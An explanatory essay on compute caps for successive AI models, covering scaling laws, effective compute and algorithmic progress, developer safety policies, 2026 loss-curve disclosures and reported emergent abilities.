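# Abrupt capability jumps and compute caps on successive AI models

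## What a compute cap on each new model is meant to guarantee

A compute cap is a proposed limit on the computing power used to train each new AI model. A developer could use at most a fixed multiple, such as two or four times, of the computing power it used to train its previous model. AI models have generally become more able as developers trained them with more computing power. The reasoning behind a cap is that if computing power rises in limited steps, ability should too, so people can test each model and correct its faults before a much stronger one exists. That inference is plausible but not certain, and its strength depends largely on what one expects the cap to guarantee.

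### Training, testing and counting

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these values in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is given an enormous amount of text, divided into short words and pieces of longer ones, called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The model's pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen before.

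Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. They may train it on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored better.

People want a model for what it can do rather than for its low pretraining loss. To find out what a model can do, developers and outside researchers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. The capability step is the difference between what a new model and its predecessor can do. People mostly estimate it from benchmark scores, although a benchmark covers only the tasks its makers thought of.

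Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and in about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Many newer models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N should count only the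 active ones. Operations used for reinforcement learning must be added to the total.

A compute cap is then a one-line formula:

C(new) ≤ k × C(old)

The compute step is the ratio of the new model's training compute to the old one's, and k is the largest step the rule allows. Steps multiply, so after n models compute can have grown by a factor of at most kⁿ. Going from GPT-3 to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, about 320 times as much compute, would take at least nine successive models if k were 2, five if k were 4, and three if k were 10. A smaller k therefore gives more opportunities to stop and test, since each model is one.

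A compute cap limits how much training compute can increase from one model to the next, but it limits growth over time only if another rule sets how long people must spend on each model before the next one starts. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the training compute of leading models grew about four- to fivefold a year over the preceding decade. A cap of k = 4 would therefore barely constrain a developer that trained one model a year, while a developer that trained a new model every two months could increase compute 64-fold in a year under a cap of k = 2. A workable rule would also have to define which older model counts as the predecessor, since a developer could otherwise train a few models in quick succession just to raise the baseline. It would also have to define which compute counts, because developers often train a model on text that a larger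 model wrote, and the smaller model's own training is then only part of the compute that shaped it.

### Why compute is an attractive unit

A developer chooses N and D before training begins, so the compute step is known before the new model exists and can be tested. Even after training, it is hard to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic (2023), the developer of Claude, acknowledged in the first version of its safety policy that nobody could yet place a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways of drawing them out. A compute cap avoids this problem because it relies on a count of operations, while a limit on ability would have to rely on measurements that can come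 out too low.

Outsiders can also check the count by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor with the data centre's records could compare that figure with the developer's without seeing the model or its training text.

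Governments have already used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes those above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ FLOP for its AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. These thresholds are fixed, so they cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. On their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A compute cap is also a ratio, so it would not go out of date as a fixed number does. Kumar and Manning did not forecast whether such a rule would make the models it covers safer.

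Compute is convenient to use, but it measures only what goes into a model. Two developers can use the same compute and end up with quite different models if one of them has better methods. Effective compute is meant to correct for this. It is the amount of training compute that the older methods would have needed to reach the same result. A model that uses three times the compute of its predecessor, with methods three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute but still satisfies a cap of k = 3. The cap could be written in effective compute instead, but nobody can count that from the hardware. Someone has to measure the trained model, usually by its loss, and work backwards, which gives up much of what made compute appealing.

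### Where the idea comes from

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement from February 2023, OpenAI wrote that at some point it may be important for the most advanced developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The sentence gives no number and doesn't specify whether growth is measured from one model to the next or from one year to the next. Only a limit on growth from one model to the next would be a compute cap in the sense of the formula above.

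Specific numbers came later in 2023, when Anthropic committed to testing a model again each time effective compute rose fourfold, and OpenAI each time it doubled. These numbers set testing intervals and did not limit how much more compute a company's next model could use than its last. A developer could still train a model with a hundred times the compute, provided it tested along the way and the tests came out well.

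Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from September 2023, divided models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were. It committed the company to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. The company also committed to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, during training if necessary, and every three months. It thought more dangerous levels might require testing at every doubling of effective compute.

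Since a model could pass a test and then become dangerous before the next one, Anthropic added a safety buffer. It aimed to design its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Suppose the warning signs first appear at effective compute E and the danger begins at 6E. A model tested just below E passes. Its next test is due just below 4E at the latest, and the model triggers it. Effective compute could then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, which gives the testers time to finish their work. The calculation assumes that someone can say how much more effective compute separates a warning sign from the ability it warns about. A compute cap relies on much the same assumption.

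The sixfold buffer requirement lasted about a year. In an October 2024 review, available on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. Unable to measure the step in capability, the company assumed that capability was then improving "more smoothly with scale" and on that basis judged the risk minimal for the time being. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

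The second version of the policy, from the same month, replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling would do. It kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the three-month interval to six, because the shorter period had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The policy has since dropped the compute interval too. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also provide a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.

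OpenAI made a similar change. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a "major algorithmic breakthrough" had occurred. The 2025 framework has no such interval. OpenAI now tests every frontier model (roughly, any of the most capable models of its day) that it plans to release, along with agents that substantially advance what AI can do and minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. One reason OpenAI gave for the revision was that advances in reasoning had made it possible to unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

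These changes don't prove that compute fails to bound ability, because Anthropic's stated reasons had to do with the immaturity of testing, and OpenAI's partly with the number of models it was releasing. But even in 2023, both companies expected gains that a compute trigger would miss, and neither relied on compute alone. Anthropic's three-month clock was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and OpenAI's clause about breakthroughs served a similar purpose.

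### The pacing debate of 2026

The question has returned as part of a wider argument about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A cap on each model's training compute is only one possible way to pace development, and the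 most detailed set of proposals so far doesn't include it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models; minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety work done in the open; a ceiling on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research; and a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors. For the compute shares, auditors inside the companies would check the allocations, and the government would track the results with a capability index, a single number that combines many benchmarks. The proposal thus uses compute because auditors can check it, but also measures capability because that is the underlying concern.

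### A bounded step and a foreseeable step

A compute cap might be meant to keep each step in capability bounded or to make it foreseeable, and these two goals are easily confused. A step is bounded if capability can rise by no more than a known amount as long as compute stays within the cap. It is foreseeable if people can tell, before the developer trains or releases the new model, roughly what that model will be able to do.

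Let A(C) be the ability of a model with training compute C, on whatever scale matters. The gain from multiplying compute by k is bounded if there is a number B such that A(kC) − A(C) ≤ B for every C in the range of interest. Requiring this for every C is demanding, because a doubling of compute that made little difference to the last three models might make a large difference to the next. A smooth curve is not enough, because ability can rise continuously and still make most of its climb within a single k-fold increase in compute.

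A large step in capability can still be foreseeable. In a hypothetical scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model, redo their projections, and conclude that cybersecurity risk will reach the "critical" level within six months, when the next model finishes training. The company therefore halts development until it has safeguards. Conversely, a small step can be partly unpredictable. A new model's average score might rise by only a few points, as expected, but nobody could have predicted which tasks would improve, and one of them might be dangerous.

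The two properties also protect people in different ways. With a bound, testers don't need a forecast. They can examine the present model, suppose that its successor is better by the largest possible step, and ask whether the safeguards would still hold, which is how Anthropic's buffer was supposed to work. A reliable forecast makes a bound unnecessary, since the developer can prepare for a large step or decide against taking it. The 2023 policies relied on forecasts as well. Anthropic was to predict each model's abilities internally before training it, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level, although these forecasts were not binding. OpenAI wanted forecasts because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to put in place. A compute cap that delivers neither property still provides extra occasions for testing. Those have some value for iterative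 deployment, the practice of releasing models in modest steps and learning from each, but much less than a guarantee would.

A limit on compute can yield either property only if its effect carries through from compute to loss, from loss to success on tasks, and from success on tasks to consequences in the world. The link between compute and loss is the most regular, and researchers have fitted formulas to it called scaling laws, but better methods can lower the loss without extra compute. The link between loss and success on tasks is looser. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small improvement in the average can hide a large improvement on a rare and difficult kind. Post-training can also raise success on tasks without any new pretraining.

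The consequences of a more capable model can be out of proportion to its gain in test scores. Anthropic gave the example of a model below the danger level that could supply information about biological weapons that no search engine would turn up, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". A modest gain in reliability, barely visible on a benchmark, might be enough to make that model useful to an attacker. A much larger gain might change nothing if the attacker lacks laboratory skill.

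## How added compute and better methods lower a model's prediction error

If developers keep building and training models the same way, they can use a short formula to calculate how much a given increase in compute will lower loss. The reduction is modest, but better methods can make it much larger.

### Loss when methods stay the same

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The first model's perplexity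 is 2. OpenAI publishes its figures as "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

The best-known formula for loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because text is never fully predictable. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister lives in" could continue with many different places. The next term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers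 call the equation the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

The team also found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a fourfold compute step means doubling both. Starting from Chinchilla, the law gives:

| Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss | Fall from previous model |
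|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | – |
| 4 | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 | 0.046 |
| 16 | 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.052 | 0.111 | 1.853 | 0.038 |
| 64 | 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.041 | 0.091 | 1.822 | 0.030 |

The first fourfold step lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.89, or the perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.6. Each later step of the same ratio lowers the loss by less. In general, if a developer multiplies compute by k and splits the increase evenly, the loss falls by

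(A/N^α) × (1 − k^(−α/2)) + (B/D^β) × (1 − k^(−β/2))

Both parts shrink as N and D grow. A developer can therefore calculate how much the loss will fall for the next model and know that no later scale-up by the same ratio will produce a larger fall. A compute cap is meant to provide this kind of bound, but this one covers only loss, not the tasks people use a model for.

The fall in error is also predictable, across much larger increases in compute than any proposed cap would allow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a similar curve to the losses of small models trained with GPT-4's methods and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code. The prediction was very accurate. If the curve holds across a 10,000-fold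 increase in compute, it should also hold across a twofold or fourfold increase.

OpenAI staff still relied on this regularity when they made GPT-4.5. In remarks quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, they said their internal code was their best test text because it had never been public, so the model could not have memorised it. They also said that each whole GPT number stood by convention for a "100x increment". If that refers to compute, a cap of k = 4 would have required at least four models to get from one number to the next. Under the Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla would lower the loss by about 0.12, so each of the four models would have brought only part of that reduction.

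Extrapolation can still go wrong. Earlier scaling laws, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan (now Anthropic's chief science officer) and colleagues, recommended putting too much of any added compute into parameters and too little into text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that traced the error to several causes, including the small size of the models and the failure to count some of their parameters.

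GPT-3 illustrates the size of the mistake. The Chinchilla law gives a loss of about 2.00 for its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and about 1.96 for the same compute spent on 51 billion parameters and just over a trillion tokens. These figures are only indicative for GPT-3, because DeepMind fitted the law's constants to its own text. The difference of 0.04 is nearly as large as the gain from Chinchilla's first fourfold step in the table, and it takes no extra compute. A developer that had trained GPT-3 could therefore have achieved the whole gain under a cap of k = 1.

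### Better methods as extra compute

To put such improvements on the same scale as compute, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. The step in effective compute is then a product:

effective compute step = compute step × compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer under a cap of k = 2 doubles its training compute and has also found methods that are four times as efficient, so its effective compute rises eightfold. Starting from Chinchilla, a twofold increase would lower the loss by 0.024 and an eightfold increase by 0.066. The developer has obeyed the cap, but the loss falls about 2.7 times as much as an auditor would calculate from the compute alone.

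A fourfold gain between two models a year apart is realistic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the compute required for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of prices for open models found about threefold.

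Estimates of past gains from better methods are uncertain, partly because training runs grew as methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues start from a widely cited estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also report an argument that correcting for this overlap might reduce that estimate by about a factor of ten.

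*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and drew a line through those that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. The required compute fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year. These figures include post-training and measure how quickly developers can match an existing ability. The first model to reach a new level may not benefit as much, so the figures apply better to a developer catching up than to one at the frontier.

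The rate matters because a compute cap applies to each model, while methods improve with time. At threefold a year, two models six months apart differ in efficiency by a factor of about 1.7, so a cap of k = 2 permits an effective step of about 3.5. At sixteenfold a year, the same cap permits an effective step of 8. A longer interval between models increases the gain from better methods. This is awkward for a policy meant to let developers take their time, because more improvements are ready for the next model the longer the current one is tested, unless the developer also pauses its research.

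"Methods" here includes the choice of training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better algorithms and better data together as software progress, and calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. Better data may well matter more than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public model design and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. These runs were tiny by current standards, and the proportions could differ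 at the frontier. An auditor cannot tell from a count of chips and hours how well a developer has chosen its training text.

Comparisons between companies show most clearly that compute alone doesn't determine loss. In September 2026, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic used around half the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. It then increased its compute tenfold and outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of perplexity. If DeepSeek adopted Magic's methods under a cap of k = 2 and got the same benefit, its next model could have a hundred times the effective compute of its last.

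### Methods whose benefit grows with compute

Many methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, so a single figure can't describe their benefit at every scale. Researchers call these methods scale-dependent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only some of a model's parameters are active for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

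Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Davidson cites, ran the clearest experiment. They trained small LSTMs and small Transformers. The LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back directly at any earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiment had fewer than 30 million parameters.

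Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested were refinements to the Transformer since 2017, which gave about the same benefit at every model size, mostly less than twofold each. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. They estimate that the move to the Transformer and the corrected balance between parameters and text account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as compute grows.

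They treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, which may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, the research group that also published Davidson's piece, cites two later estimates, a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely in size, but in both the gain grows with compute.

If this is right, some of what people have called progress in methods was a delayed effect of larger training runs. In Forethought's projection, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute. Had training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been about 155-fold, mostly from the Transformer.

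A fixed ceiling on training runs would also hold back the methods that need large runs to work well, and Forethought concludes that this would make the ceiling more effective than earlier estimates implied. The effect helps a compute cap less, because a cap lets compute keep rising from model to model, and each increase can make the methods developers already have more effective.

Scale dependence also makes the next step harder to predict, because developers usually try out a method in small runs first. In Davidson's invented example, a team that tested mixture of experts only at 10²⁰ FLOP would expect a 10% gain but get a fourfold one in the full-sized run. A method can also do worse at scale than in small runs. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training text helps small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. Developers can address this by testing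 a method at several sizes and fitting a separate curve for it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They can then still forecast the loss, provided that the new method's curve stays regular up to the full size.

Davidson asked whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off explosive progress without new hardware. His calculation is equally useful for a compute cap. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It finds from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The effective compute step is therefore tenfold, with a factor of 3 from added compute and about 3.3 from better methods.

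Suppose the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. Most of the gain from methods would then have been available without any increase in compute. A rule that allowed no growth in compute would have reduced this effective step from 10 to 2.5, which is still bigger than a cap of k = 2 appears to allow.

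Davidson guesses that real companies are in this position. They probably compare their methods every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and can't have inflated the results much. The guess is reasonable, but only the companies could confirm it, by publishing the efficiency gains they measure with compute held constant.

### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

Outsiders knew very little about the losses of leading models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress for use in safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The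 test text is OpenAI's own code, and code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so these losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently, then analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had released or tested since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 (about 0.12) than in the three years before (about 0.07). Thirteen points are few for fitting two lines and a break between them. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up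 range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

The Chinchilla law makes this acceleration surprising. If methods stay fixed and compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss should fall more and more slowly, as it does in the table above. If it instead fell several times faster, either effective compute started to grow much faster or the measurement is misleading. OpenAI's chart plots loss by date, so it doesn't show whether compute or methods caused the faster fall. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would come close to answering the question.

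One explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit before, in a few successive and perhaps overlapping scale-ups. The timing fits this account, since Spud appeared close to the break in METR's fit and preceded GPT-6.2 Astra by five or six months, longer than the three or four months outsiders usually estimate for the largest training runs. gw doesn't claim certainty but calls this the hypothesis to beat.

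Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more useful over the same period, mainly through post-training. Pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A backlog would produce this pattern of slow and then rapid improvement. If that is the cause, the rate since February 2026 is weak evidence about the rate in 2027.

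The flat stretch might instead be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written on AI scaling, raised the possibility that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but sees some reason for caution, because the sample of test code is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Changing the tokenizer can distort the average loss per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss rises by 11%. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the early part of the curve could look flatter than it should, which would make the later acceleration look larger. But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't account for a steep fall in 2026.

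Ord also suggested that recent models might do better on this test simply because developers now train them on more code. For *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, so the models that predicted code well generally predicted the other text well too. Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models, and a developer that had shifted heavily towards code could still be an exception.

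Anthropic's loss record is a partial check, because it comes from a different company and uses a different test text. Kaplan published it as a chart on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. The Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心 gives the chart's values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss was 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

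From the first Claude to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by 0.034 in almost two years. In the seven months from April to November 2026, it fell by 0.025, more than twice the rate. But nearly half of the later fall comes from models that Anthropic has not released, and METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that the contrast may be partly because OpenAI's curve was so flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

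This evidence makes it unlikely that the speed-up at both companies was purely an artefact. A backlog at OpenAI would explain why the change was sharper there. Neither company has published enough to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

The backlog explanation is the troubling one for a compute cap, because gains that average threefold a year need not arrive evenly. If two years of improvements went into one model, they would combine to about a ninefold gain. Under a cap of k = 2, effective compute would then rise about 18-fold from one model to the next. A cap can itself create a backlog when it delays a model while research continues. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise the same concern about a limit on loss.

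### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The strongest evidence that methods now matter more than the size of a training run came with Anthropic's loss curve. On the day of Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tended to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心, he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less.

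The figure matters to regulators because two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering that threshold to 10²⁵, so the disclosure also supports its policy position. That is no reason to doubt the figure, which the company's embedded evaluators are well placed to check.

Kaplan went further than the disclosure, writing, according to 机器之心, that better methods had become the main source of capability growth over the past few years, and that a model's loss is now a much better indicator of its ability than its total training compute. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research.

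If he is right, a compute cap could become irrelevant without anyone breaking it. A developer that trains every model with the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a compute step of 1 each time and complies with any cap that allows growth. All of its progress would come from better methods, the part of the effective compute step that the cap doesn't limit. The scale-dependent methods described above make this somewhat less likely, since some of them would stop yielding new gains once training runs stopped growing. Davidson's calculation suggests that this loss might be fairly small.

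The disclosure alone doesn't establish any of this, because it gives an upper limit for most of the models and leaves out the compute of each one. If one Claude model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor 8 × 10²⁵, both would fall below the threshold, but a cap of k = 2 would have blocked the fourfold increase. Estimating how much a cap would have slowed Anthropic in 2026 would require the compute and loss of each model.

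Kaplan also thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it outside the final training run for experiments, generating synthetic training text and reinforcement learning. A cap on the compute used to train each new model would leave a developer free to use more for synthetic text and for the experiments that produce better methods.

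## Reported jumps in ability and the argument that scoring creates them

A developer that keeps its methods fixed can predict how much additional compute will lower a model's loss, but success on tasks is harder to predict. In 2022 several groups of researchers reported that models below a certain size failed completely at some tasks, while a larger one succeeded. They called such abilities emergent. If the jumps are real, a dangerous ability could appear between one model and the next even if a compute cap kept every step in loss small. Other researchers replied that the models had been improving steadily and that the jumps came from the way people scored the answers.

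### The first reports

In an early account of the problem, Anthropic researchers Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss on a broad body of text is predictable, and its average performance across many tasks roughly tracks that loss, but its performance on a particular task can change abruptly. Their clearest example is GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than six billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

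They compared the mismatch to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. They added that nobody may know about an ability until a user happens to ask for it. Any list of measured jumps is therefore likely to be incomplete.

The largest body of evidence came from the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench, for which 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, performance on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others it stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped. The benchmark's creators called this "breakthrough" behaviour. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, lists detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks with the sharpest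 breakthroughs.

The standard definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rises well above it. They gave the training compute at which this happened for about two dozen abilities, including these:

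- GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10²³ for a similar set of sums.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Models with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.
- Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were still guessing at their largest sizes. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

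In the last case, experts misjudged what more compute would do. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might have caused it to fail on Word in Context, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM succeeded on the task without the major design change they had suggested.

Some techniques also didn't help models below a certain size. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results on mathematical word problems only in models trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. Someone who had tried it only on smaller models would have concluded that it didn't work.

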